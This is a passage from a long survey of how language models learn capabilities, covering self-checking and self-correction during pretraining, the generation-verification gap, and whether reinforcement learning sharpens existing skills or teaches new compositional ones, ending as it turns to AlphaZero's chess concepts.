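Paleka can accept most of this. He writes elsewhere that research involves taste and other intangibles that "we don't really know how to train for", so he does not suppose that spending can produce any ability at any time. A more defensible version of his argument is that companies invest in the abilities they want among those they know how to train. Automatic checking determines which abilities are possible, and investment determines which of those come first. This version is consistent with the evidence on both mathematics, which is easy to check automatically, and judgement, which is hard to check. It also makes the explanations harder to separate, since companies may have invested so much in coding because it responded so well to training.

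### How to separate investment from ease of learning

Light fine-tuning could reveal how much ability developers have left unused. Researchers would fine-tune one model on the same small number of examples of a coding task and a neglected task, such as scheduling hospital shifts, that takes people about as long and is as easy to score. Snell and colleagues used a similar method to bring out hidden skills in early checkpoints. If the scheduling score rose from 40 to 65 percent while the coding score rose from 70 to 73, that would support Paleka's claim about poor elicitation. If both barely changed, the model would probably lack the scheduling skill.

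In a more expensive experiment, developers would build practice environments for the neglected task, run reinforcement learning on it, and compare the gain per unit of compute with the gain from training the same starting model equally on code. Equal gains would suggest that coding came first because companies chose it. A much smaller gain on the neglected task would suggest that coding is easier for a language model to learn, at least from that starting point. The pretraining data would still favour code, so researchers would ideally repeat the comparison with a model pretrained on as much text about hospital schedules as about programming. Nobody has that much text on hospital schedules, which is a reason to think that the abundance of code matters.

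An easier test would be to take an open model whose developers left the web's natural mix of text alone before mid-training, and score its checkpoints on short programs and on other tasks of similar length. If coding was ahead before mid-training began, targeted effort couldn't be the cause. If coding moved ahead only once developers added selected data, investment would look more important.

Paleka expects companies to neglect other work for a long time, and models to improve at it rapidly once companies turn to it. In METR's 2025 data, time horizons for computer use were much shorter than those for software but grew about as fast. This is weak evidence against him, because the estimates for computer use were among the noisiest in the study and companies had not finished automating their own research. If models suddenly improved at many neglected jobs soon after companies began to train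 for them, that would be much stronger evidence in his favour. If companies made the same effort and models still improved slowly, it would seem more likely that models learned to code early because coding is easy for them to learn.

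## Self-correction and self-checking before reinforcement learning

To correct an answer, or to choose which of its answers to train on, a model has to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Researchers have found signs of this ability in pretraining checkpoints, but a model can show these signs long before its checks help it much. Before these findings, a common view in early 2025 was that language models learn the ability during reinforcement learning, after pretraining.

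### DeepSeek's claim about reflection

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a language model it made by applying reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards directly to a base model, without supervised fine-tuning first. The company claimed that behaviours such as reflection "emerge as a result of the model's interaction with the reinforcement ..." (quoted in Shah, Rushton and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*). Reflection here means going back over earlier reasoning, judging it and changing course if necessary.

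A revised version of the company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that the model's score on a mathematics competition for high-school students rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during reinforcement learning. The model's use of ten words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", rose to five to seven times its starting level. "Wait" hardly appeared early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. In one solution, the model stopped partway through the algebra, wrote of an "aha moment" and started again from the original equation.

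These counts show that the model reflected more often after reinforcement learning, but not that it couldn't reflect before. They are also rough, because the model's answers grew much longer during training, and a longer answer contains more of most words, including "but" and "however", which were both on the list. The developers doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, around the time that "wait" became common. DeepSeek's researchers described the result more cautiously in the later version published in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). They write that reflection "seemed to emerge organically", and that pretrained checkpoints already have substantial potential for complex reasoning.

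### Planted errors and the word "Wait"

Shah and colleagues, at the AI company Essential AI, looked for reflection in models that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. They evaluated 40 checkpoints from the pretraining of three OLMo-2 models, which have 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, on six tests that cover mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge.

In one version of each test, the researchers used a stronger model to plant a small error in a correct solution, such as a wrong starting number, a missing step or multiplication in place of addition. They discarded any case where the final answer was still right. They then gave the checkpoint the question and the flawed solution, added the word "Wait," and let it continue. The other version used the model's own flawed reasoning. The researchers collected the questions that every checkpoint of a given size had answered wrongly, and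 gave each checkpoint its own failed attempt followed by "Wait,".

They counted any right answer as a correction, whether or not the model mentioned a mistake. Separately, they used another language model to find answers that explicitly recognised an error. Checked against human labels, this classifier missed between a quarter and two fifths of such answers, but nearly all the answers it flagged did recognise an error.

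Across the 240 combinations of six tests and 40 checkpoints, the checkpoint corrected at least one planted error in 231 and at least one error of its own in 154. As early as 38 billion tokens into its main pretraining stage, about 1 percent of the way through, the smallest model objected to a flawed solution on the grounds that 42.6 is not a whole number. Accuracy on planted errors also rose with training. Its correlation with the logarithm of pretraining compute averaged 0.76 across the six tests, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line increase.

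### How often the models really corrected themselves

The two counts use a very low threshold. One set of planted errors contained 9,070 problems, and a checkpoint counted if it solved just one of them. Self-improvement depends on how often a model corrects itself, and that rate differs a great deal between the two versions of the test.

Shah and colleagues report that with more pretraining, models of all three sizes came to solve most of the problems in a cleaned-up set of school mathematics by explicitly recognising the planted error. The models still rarely corrected their own errors. The researchers show the rates only in plots, but their counts allow a rough estimate. On the original set of school mathematics problems, 12 of the 40 checkpoints corrected none of their own errors, although each had between 68 and 140 to correct. A checkpoint that could correct 5 percent of its errors would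 fail to correct any of 68 errors only about 3 percent of the time (0.95⁶⁸ ≈ 0.03), so those 12 could probably correct fewer than one error in 20. Improvement with training was also weaker on the models' own errors, where the correlation between accuracy and compute averaged only about 0.36, and was 0.09 on general-knowledge questions.

The choice of questions partly explains the low rates. A question that every checkpoint gets wrong is likely to be hard, so the models might correct their ordinary mistakes more often. But the test was lenient in other ways. Every solution the models saw was wrong, so a model that always abandoned its first answer would not be penalized, and the results don't show how often these models would have abandoned a correct solution. A lucky second guess also counted as a correction.

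"Wait," is itself a hint that something is wrong. To see how much it helped, the researchers repeated one planted-error test with no added text, and again with the words "Wait, I made a mistake". Even with no hint, the models solved more problems as pretraining went on. The results with "Wait," alone fitted the formula

accuracy = e × A₁ + (1 − e) × A₀,

where e is the share of answers in which the model explicitly recognises an error, A₁ is its accuracy when the text admits a mistake, and A₀ is its accuracy when it has no hint and doesn't mention one. Suppose that A₁ is 50 percent and A₀ is 10 percent. A model that recognises an error in 30 percent of cases would then score 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 10 = 22 percent. Once a model has recognised that something is wrong, in other words, it does about as well as if the text had told it so. Much of the improvement during pretraining came from a rise in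 e.

Next-token prediction may make it hard for models to notice errors, because most text is consistent with what came before it. The researchers compared the probabilities that models gave to the right and wrong answers after misleading reasoning. The models generally favoured the wrong answer, which followed from the reasoning. This preference shrank during pretraining and almost disappeared in some checkpoints of the largest model.

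### Reflection without a prompt

In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured how often a base model reconsiders its reasoning without being prompted. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters reconsidered its reasoning in about 0.6 percent of its answers. A related model, fine-tuned on the output of DeepSeek's R1, did so in nearly all of its answers.

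The researchers then took the fine-tuned model's reasoning, cut it off just before the word "wait", and had the base model continue from there. The base model now reflected in 18.6 percent of cases. Its internal activity also differed between the points where it went on to reflect and similar points where it didn't. Strengthening the activity pattern that goes with reflection raised scores by up to 12 percent without further training. So pretraining seems to have given the model some capacity to reflect that it hardly ever used.

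The comparison has two weaknesses. A model can write "wait" without having found an error, and in one of the paper's examples the fine-tuned model keeps double-checking an answer that is already right. Zhu and colleagues also treat the fine-tuned model as if it was trained from the base model they tested, but DeepSeek lists a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics as its starting point. Fine-tuning may therefore not explain the whole difference between 0.6 percent and nearly 100 percent.

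### The generation-verification gap

Counting reflections doesn't tell us whether a model's checks are any use. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, proposed using the generation-verification gap instead. If J(f) is the average score of all the answers from model f, and J(f*) is the average score of those that it accepts, the gap is

gap = J(f*) − J(f).

The model in the earlier example, which was right 40 percent of the time, had a gap of 27 percentage points. Suppose another model is also right 40 percent of the time but judges its own answers less accurately, accepting 80 percent of the right ones and 40 percent of the wrong ones. About 57 percent of the answers it accepts are right, so its gap is 17 points.

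For any model that accepts or rejects each answer,

gap = a(1 − a)(t − r) / (at + (1 − a)r),

where a is the share of its answers that are right, t is the share of right answers that it accepts, and r is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The gap is zero if t and r are equal. If the model accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, the gap is negative, and training on the accepted answers would tend to make the model worse.

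The size of the gap depends on how much room there is to improve. A model that is right 99 percent of the time can gain at most one point, even with perfect judgement. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the gain by the largest gain possible. For the weaker judge, the largest possible gain is 60 points, from 40 to 100 percent, so the relative gap is about 29 percent. (Their full definition makes this calculation for each question separately and averages the results.)

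### Which models gain from their own checks

Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models from several families, including Qwen, Llama and Yi. Using base models keeps the effects of pretraining separate from those of later stages. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once. The researchers compared several ways of judging. In one, the score was the probability the model gave to the word "Correct". In another, the model wrote out its reasoning and then gave a mark from 1 to 10.

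On two sets of mathematics problems, the smallest models, including two Qwen models with 0.5 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, had a gap of zero or less under nearly every method, although they could answer some of the questions. However, the result depends on the method of judging, so it is too strong to say that small models cannot check themselves. One of the small Qwen models had a gap of 3.4 points when only the answers it scored highest by the probability of "Correct" were kept, more than the 2.4 points of a 72-billion-parameter model in the same family.

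The relative gap grew with pretraining compute when models wrote out their reasoning and gave a score, and the growth looked roughly linear in the logarithm of compute. The absolute gap showed no such trend, because stronger models make fewer errors and the remaining ones are harder to detect. When one model judged another's answers, the gap grew with the judge's pretraining compute and shrank with that of the model that wrote the answers, so these effects oppose each other when a single model improves at both jobs.

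The kind of task also mattered. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point even for a model that answered 41 percent of them correctly. Rereading an answer can't supply a fact the model never learned. Song and colleagues also tried sudoku puzzles on a four-by-four grid, where checking a solution should be much easier than finding one. Only the largest models benefited, but their gains were large. One model with 72 billion parameters solved about 9 percent of the puzzles, and about 26 percent of the solutions it kept after checking were right. The researchers suspect that the smaller models' pretraining data included examples of people checking mathematics but not sudoku. Their suggestion fits the frequency explanation for the order of skills, but they made it only after seeing the results.

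Repeating the process brought little further improvement. Song and colleagues trained models on the answers that passed the models' own checks, then had the improved models generate and check new ones. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about equally fast in models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The models' answers also became less varied, perhaps because the models rejected unusual answers that were correct. Some of the improvement in the first round came from learning the required answer format, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the gain from checking.

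### Why outside feedback helps

The weakness of self-checking is that the same model makes the mistake and looks for it. If a model misreads "every other day" as "every day" and calculates a total from that, it will find nothing wrong when it rechecks the arithmetic, and it may misread the question the same way again. By contrast, when a program fails a test, the model gets information it didn't already have.

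*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) supports this for post-trained models. It tested 21 of them as solvers and as judges on nine datasets, and found that models gained least from judging their own answers. Better solvers gained no more from self-checking than weaker ones did. They were also more likely than weaker solvers to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own model family, though slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Getting better at solving problems had evidently not removed models' bias towards their own mistakes.

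Earlier work reviewed in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) found that asking a model to revise its answer without new information can even lower its score. The review concludes that models struggle mainly to find the error, and especially to locate it in a chain of reasoning. This agrees with the formula for the "Wait," experiment, in which models did much better once they had recognised a mistake.

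Newer methods get more out of self-checking, though they haven't removed these limits. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), Qwen3 models wrote eight candidate answers to each question, checked them and used the results to select their training data. Even the 0.6-billion-parameter model improved by an average of 3.2 points in mathematics, 4.4 in science and 2.1 in coding. It gained less, and less consistently, than the larger models, and its score on one difficult exam fell from 12.3 to 11.4 percent. Since this model is hardly bigger than the ones that failed in most of Song and colleagues' tests, the number of parameters alone doesn't determine whether a model can learn from its own checks.

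*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) compared a model that learned from its own feedback with one that learned from a separately trained checker. The first model went from solving 29.8 percent of problems on the first attempt to 39.4 percent after 20 rounds of feedback and revision, and the second went from 31.2 to 43.3 percent. Self-feedback thus produced most of the gain, and the gain lasted for many more rounds than in Song and colleagues' experiment. But the models revised their answers in these rounds without being retrained, and both had already been through reinforcement learning with an answer key until it brought no further improvement. The result is therefore better evidence of what self-checking can add to a well-trained model than of how early the skill appears.

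### Answering, checking and fixing

Language models seem to learn to answer a given kind of question before they can usefully check their own answers. Part of this order follows from how researchers measure the gap. If a model accepted 80 percent of its right answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones, as before, but was right only 1 percent of the time, only 2 percent of the answers it accepted would be right. That is a gain of one point, because there would be so few right answers to find. Song and colleagues' small models are better evidence for the order, since they produced right answers and still mostly failed to pick them out. However, the researchers compared finished models and didn't follow one model through its training.

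Getting better at answering doesn't necessarily make a model better at checking. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three small Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems, and tested how accurately they could judge another model's solutions:

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
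|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to solve problems barely changed the smallest model's judgement, made the middle one's worse, and improved the largest one's nearly as much as training to judge did. Training to judge made all three models about as good at solving problems as training to solve did. Checking may therefore lag behind answering partly because developers usually reward answers. Training to judge still needed an answer key to determine which judgements were right, so the models didn't learn to check themselves unaided.

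For isolated facts, the order can be reversed. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, fine-tuned eight models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. The models could consistently tell whether a proposed answer was right before they could produce it. GPT 5.4, a commercial model, showed a similar difference on real basketball results from around 2013. It gave the right score for about half of the games, but when given scores to check, it accepted 80 percent of the correct ones and rejected 88 percent of the wrong ones.

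This is consistent with the near-zero gap on trivia, because recognising a supplied answer is a different task from checking one's own. If GPT 5.4 rejected its own wrong scores as reliably as the supplied ones, filtering would raise its accuracy from 50 to about 87 percent. The gain would probably be smaller, because the model already finds its own wrong scores plausible. Being able to recognise the right score also doesn't help if the model never produces it. Davidson and colleagues taught the facts through fine-tuning, so their results don't show for certain that models learn to recognise facts first in pretraining. But the results do limit the claim that answering comes first to cases where a model judges its own work.

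Noticing an error seems to come before fixing it. In one of Shah and colleagues' tests, a model has to find an input that would make a short program produce a given output. Checkpoints began to label their earlier answers as wrong much sooner in pretraining than they began to correct them. Across all six tests, the share of answers in which models pointed out their own errors had an average correlation of about 0.72 with the logarithm of compute, twice the correlation for correcting them. But all of those earlier answers were wrong, so a model could correctly label one as wrong without having found the mistake. To repair a long solution, it would usually need to identify which step had failed, and that remains difficult for models even after much more training.

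## What reinforcement learning adds to a partly trained language model

Language models seldom correct their own mistakes unaided during pretraining. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an external check scores a model's answers, so the model can learn without judging its own work, as long as some of its attempts succeed. A model could therefore start to improve from practice before it can reliably check itself, and researchers have begun to measure how much pretraining it needs first.

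### Starting early in pretraining

Developers normally use reinforcement learning only after pretraining. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested whether it could work earlier. They pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them mathematics, and saved checkpoints along the way. They then trained copies of each checkpoint with reinforcement learning alone, with supervised fine-tuning alone, or with the standard pipeline of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

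After 4 billion tokens, the model solved about 2 percent of a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised this to about 18 percent. By 10 billion tokens, a fifth of the way through pretraining, reinforcement learning alone, which used no worked solutions, did as well as the standard pipeline with fine-tuning on one worked solution per problem. With about 23 solutions per problem, the standard pipeline did better on single attempts.

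A model can evidently learn from its own attempts after 4 billion tokens, but not reliably. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve even though they differed from successful ones only in their random seed. The figure of 18 percent comes from a successful run. In one failed run, the training reward rose almost exactly as it did in a successful one, but on new problems the model earned only the small reward that the researchers gave for correct formatting.

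Starting reinforcement learning early in pretraining doesn't keep total compute low. Pretraining on the first 4 billion tokens took only about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations by the formula C = 6ND. But pretraining and reinforcement learning each took several days, so a fair test of the equal-compute reading would have to count the compute used in both.

On harder, competition-style problems, reinforcement learning alone helped less, and the standard pipeline stayed ahead throughout pretraining. Bansal and colleagues tried using a larger model and adding pretraining text. A model with 4 billion parameters, pretrained on the same text, started from higher scores but gained no more from reinforcement learning than the smaller model did. A model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on 10 billion extra tokens of mostly mathematics, gained much more. The extra text added 20 percent to the pretraining compute,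 while the larger model quadrupled it. Some of the added text was solutions to problems much like those in the test, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of closely relevant text than about the effect of mathematics in general.

### How often a model has to succeed

For independent attempts that each succeed with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Researchers estimate the share of a test's problems that a model can solve within k tries by averaging its chance of at least one success in k tries over all the problems. If the model solves a problem in 1 percent of its attempts, it has about an 8 percent chance of solving it at least once in eight tries and a 27.5 percent chance in 32.

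The size of the group matters because of how the usual training algorithm works. In group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt receives the score

A = (r − m) / s,

where r is its reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The algorithm makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it scores about 2.6 and each failure scores about −0.4. If all eight fail, they all have the same reward, and the algorithm can't tell which to encourage.

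If the success rate is 0.01 percent, a group of eight attempts contains a success only 0.08 percent of the time. Out of 10,000 groups, about eight would teach the model anything, compared with about 770 at a success rate of 1 percent. Using groups of 64 would raise the number of useful groups from about eight to about 64, but would require eight times as many attempts. Agents trained from scratch face the same difficulty without pretraining to raise their initial success rate.

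A low average score can make a model's chance of learning look worse than it is. A model that averages 2 percent might solve a tenth of the problems on 20 percent of its attempts and never solve the rest. Bansal and colleagues used groups of 32 attempts, so nearly every group on those easier problems would include a success, and what the model learned from them might help it solve others. This may be why such a weak checkpoint could improve.

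They also found that checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterwards, and they suggest using pass@k before training to predict whether training will work. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the two scores would also rise together if training added the same amount to every checkpoint.

### Habits that help a model learn from practice

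Two models can start with similar scores and gain very different amounts from the same training. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two base models of about the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models played badly at first. After 250 steps of identical training, Qwen solved about 60 percent of the puzzles and Llama about 30 percent.

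The researchers looked for four habits in the models' written reasoning: checking intermediate results (verification), abandoning an approach that isn't working (backtracking), setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before reinforcement learning began. Its verification and backtracking increased as its scores rose, while Llama showed little of either throughout.

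To test whether the habits caused the improvement, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that another model had written to display the habits, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now did about as well as Qwen. It did equally well when the solutions showed the habits but had wrong final answers. When the examples contained only meaningless filler of the same length, Llama stayed at 30 to 35 percent, so longer answers alone didn't help.

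A model can also learn these habits in pretraining. Gandhi and colleagues found that the habits are uncommon even in web pages about mathematics. They selected pages that contained them, had a larger model rewrite these pages as questions with reasoning and answers, and continued Llama's pretraining on the result. This again raised Llama to Qwen's level, although the new data came to only 8.3 million tokens, less than a millionth of the text used to pretrain K2-Horizon. An equal amount of text rewritten from pages without the habits helped little.

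These results suggest that the early signs of reflection in pretraining matter more than the models' low rates of self-correction imply. A model that checks its work but usually fails to fix it may still succeed occasionally, and reinforcement learning can make the successful checks more common. Checking would then help a model improve even when an outside program grades its answers. But the evidence comes from one game, Countdown, and mostly from two small models. Countdown suits trial and error unusually well, and Gandhi and colleagues expect that coding or creative writing may depend on different habits.

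### The case that reinforcement learning only sharpens

A model may score higher after reinforcement learning because it can solve new problems, or because it now reliably solves problems it used to solve occasionally. Researchers call the second possibility sharpening. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning at large values of k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. If training had added new skills, the trained model should solve more problems than the original no matter how many attempts both were given.

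With one attempt per problem, the models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percent ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

Training can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) while lowering the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). Suppose a model solves problem A on 30 percent of attempts and problem B on 1 percent. Training raises A to 90 percent but reduces B to zero, perhaps because the model drops an unusual approach that only B requires. Average pass@1 rises from 15.5 to 45 percent. Given 256 attempts, the original model almost always solves A and has a 92 percent chance of solving B, while the trained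 model solves only A, so average pass@256 falls from 96 to 50 percent. Yue and colleagues saw a milder version of this during one training run, in which pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell.

A model given hundreds of tries may reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems. The original model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions used valid reasoning. The original models also assigned high probability to solutions that the trained models wrote. By contrast, distillation, which is fine-tuning on the written reasoning of a stronger model, raised pass@k at every k they tested.

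The results are good evidence that this kind of training can narrow a model's range. Sharpening still matters, because a model that finds a correct proof once in 256 attempts is of little use unless something can pick out the right one. If the model finds a correct proof nine times in ten, it can build on it in the next step of a longer task.

### The case for new skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that standard benchmarks are poor tests of whether reinforcement learning teaches new skills, because base models can already solve most of the problems given enough tries, which leaves little to teach. They designed a task that couldn't have appeared in pretraining, using 25 functions that alter a string of characters, with meaningless names such as "func_16". A Llama model with 8 billion parameters first learned through fine-tuning what each function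 does. In the second stage, it had to predict the result of applying one function to the output of another. It no longer saw the definitions, and the only feedback was whether its answer was right.

The researchers tested the model on functions they had left out of the second stage. Reinforcement learning on combinations of two functions raised its accuracy on combinations of three from about 5 to 30 percent, and on combinations of four from 1 to 15 percent. Reinforcement learning on single functions left both accuracies close to zero. The researchers also used the two-function problems for rejection fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict its own correct solutions token by token. Its accuracy on combinations of three then never exceeded 2.6 percent.

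An earlier paper, *OMEGA* (2025), reports that models mostly failed on problems that combined two mathematical skills they had learned separately through reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues suggest the models failed because the training never rewarded them for combining skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports this explanation. It reports that practice on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks, and that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

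In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) could check every step of what a model had learned. They pretrained a small model to rewrite strings of letters one step at a time by fixed rules, then used reinforcement learning to train it to reduce a long string to a single letter within a length limit on its answers. On harder problems, the ordinary steps exceeded the limit, so the model needed shortcuts. At the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts per problem, but after reinforcement learning it could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

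The model first got better at single steps and only later began to combine them. For instance, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", a model can learn to turn "bae" directly into "a". The model discovered many valid shortcuts like this and reused them on later problems. Rejection fine-tuning also found some, but it produced many invalid ones because it copies every step of a successful attempt, including mistakes that didn't prevent success. GRPO also learns from failures, so it makes a step less likely if it is more common in failed attempts than in successful ones. The researchers saw a similar expansion when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, to simplify logical circuits.

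Reinforcement learning can combine steps from earlier training into procedures that the original model would practically never produce. If the original model fails a thousand times, its chance of success is probably very small, but it may not be zero. Some of the dispute is therefore about whether a new arrangement of old steps counts as a new skill. In ordinary speech it often does, because someone who knows how to add and multiply still has to learn long multiplication.

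### What decides between sharpening and new skills

Bansal and colleagues propose that supervised fine-tuning causes the sharpening. When they applied reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, pass@1 rose but pass@32 fell slightly. When they applied it directly to the pretrained checkpoint, both rose. They suspect that a fine-tuned model has already been trained on solutions to the practice problems and so is less likely to discover new ones.

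This can't fully explain Yue and colleagues' results. Their coding models had been fine-tuned, but for mathematics they compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning without fine-tuning first, and the base models still scored higher at large k. One possible reason for the disagreement is that Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, while the base models in the earlier study often needed more attempts to catch up. Another is that a finished base model may have been trained on many worked solutions during mid-training, which could have much the same effect as fine-tuning.

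A broader explanation is that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how difficult the practice problems are. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on artificial word problems requiring 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which largely rules out lucky guesses. On problems in this range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 on those problems and on longer ones, by up to 42 percent. The gains disappeared when the practice problems were too far beyond what the model could already do.

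Zhang and colleagues place the useful problems at the model's "edge of competence". They argue that Yue and colleagues observed sharpening because pretraining had already covered their tests well, while Yuan and colleagues observed new skills because the model still had plenty to learn about their string functions. This explanation fits both studies better than one based on fine-tuning alone. It also suggests that developers could choose practice problems that a model usually fails on the first attempt but solves at least once in many attempts.

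The same study varied how much of the pretraining data covered a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. When the new setting made up 0.1 percent of the pretraining examples or less, reinforcement learning couldn't get the model to apply its arithmetic there. At 1 percent it could, even though those examples were all of the simplest kind. Reinforcement learning therefore needs some relevant pretraining to build on, but a little can be enough.

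### Parts that fail to combine

Ordinary reinforcement learning may fail to help a model solve a problem even when the model has every skill the problem requires. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, showed this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 47105 into 71054 and then into 01054. Qu fine-tuned three small language models until they did each operation almost perfectly, then tested them on sequences of two to four operations that included both. None of the models solved any of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each.

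After reinforcement learning, two of the three models still solved nothing. The third, Gemma-3-1B, solved 48 percent on a single attempt. Qu found in the training records that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 practice problems at least once before training began. If it had solved each of these only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000, which was apparently enough for learning to start.

A few examples of complete solutions made a large difference. After fine-tuning on 100 of them, one of the models that had learned nothing could solve 6 percent of the problems on a single attempt, and reinforcement learning raised this to 45 percent. With 300 examples, fine-tuning brought the model to 75 percent and reinforcement learning raised this to 99 percent. In the second case, the model could already solve most of the problems before reinforcement learning, which mainly made it solve them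 more reliably.

Qu uses these results to distinguish three situations. If a model can already produce complete solutions, reinforcement learning makes it produce them more often. If it has the parts but can't combine them, it may need examples of whole solutions first. If it lacks some of the parts, it usually needs more pretraining or fine-tuning. The last two situations can be hard to tell apart. Some models that had seen the second operation only inside longer solutions used it correctly there but failed when Qu tested it alone, so testing skills separately can miss one the model has.

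Two other studies also found that models needed examples of combination before reinforcement learning could help. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning on two-part problems, reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to problems with three to five parts, but achieved nothing without those examples. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, had models write programs that transform coloured grids. Models trained only on one-step programs solved none of the two-step problems, even after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on 250 two-step examples raised pass@64 to about 34 percent, provided that no single step could produce the same result as the two together. Turning a grid upside down and then reversing it left to right is the same as rotating it by half a turn, so a model can learn that case without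 learning to combine steps. Reinforcement learning in these experiments added about 2 points at 64 attempts and nothing at 256 or more.

*Select and Improve* describes its result as in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues, whose model learned to combine functions without any such examples. The exploration problem may account for much of the difference. Rejection fine-tuning trains only on correct answers, so Yuan and colleagues' model must have solved some two-function problems before it had learned to solve them well. It also solved about 5 percent of three-function problems at the start. Reinforcement learning therefore had correct answers to reinforce from the beginning, which it lacked with Qu's two unsuccessful models.

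### Getting past a success rate of zero

Developers can sometimes create a learning signal where there is none by rewarding partial success. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to write programs in an invented language that controls a robot factory. The model solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts at each, and it did not improve under reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward. The researchers then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. This helped for about 100 steps, but the model still almost never wrote a fully correct program after that.

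But the model had moved close enough to a solution for the stricter pass-or-fail reward to work. When the researchers switched back to that reward, the model succeeded less than 1 percent of the time for about 450 steps, and then its score rose abruptly to nearly 100 percent. A developer who stopped training after 400 steps would have concluded that the model couldn't learn the task.

Programs are easy to give partial credit, because they can pass some tests and fail others. Sun and colleagues note, however, that grading the intermediate steps of a mathematical argument is expensive and hard to do at scale. They also used programs that simulate bouncing balls to test how far newly learned skills carried over to other problems. Trained models coped fairly well with harder versions of familiar problems and with new combinations of them, but remained weak on problems that needed a different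 kind of solution, such as recognising a special starting position from which the ball repeats the same path forever.

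## What reinforcement-learning agents trained from scratch learn first

Sun and colleagues taught a Qwen model to program a robot factory in a language it had never seen, but the model already knew how to program. An agent trained from scratch begins with random weights, so its first successes have to come from more or less random actions. Researchers have recorded the order in which such agents learn the skills of chess, hide-and-seek and Minecraft. None of these orders includes programming or research, either because of how the agents learn or because the games don't contain them.

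### Chess

AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search program. For each position, the network gives every possible move a probability and estimates who is winning. The search program uses these outputs to explore how the game might continue. AlphaZero plays against itself, and training pushes the network's probabilities towards the moves that the search explored most, and its estimate towards the game's final result.

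McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, followed the network through a million training steps. At each checkpoint, they approximated its estimate v of who was winning with the formula

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₆c₆ + b).

Each c is a score for one chess concept, such as king safety or material (the relative value of the two sides' pieces). Stockfish, a conventional chess program, calculates these scores from the position. The weights w measure how much each concept counts in the network's judgement, and the function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1.

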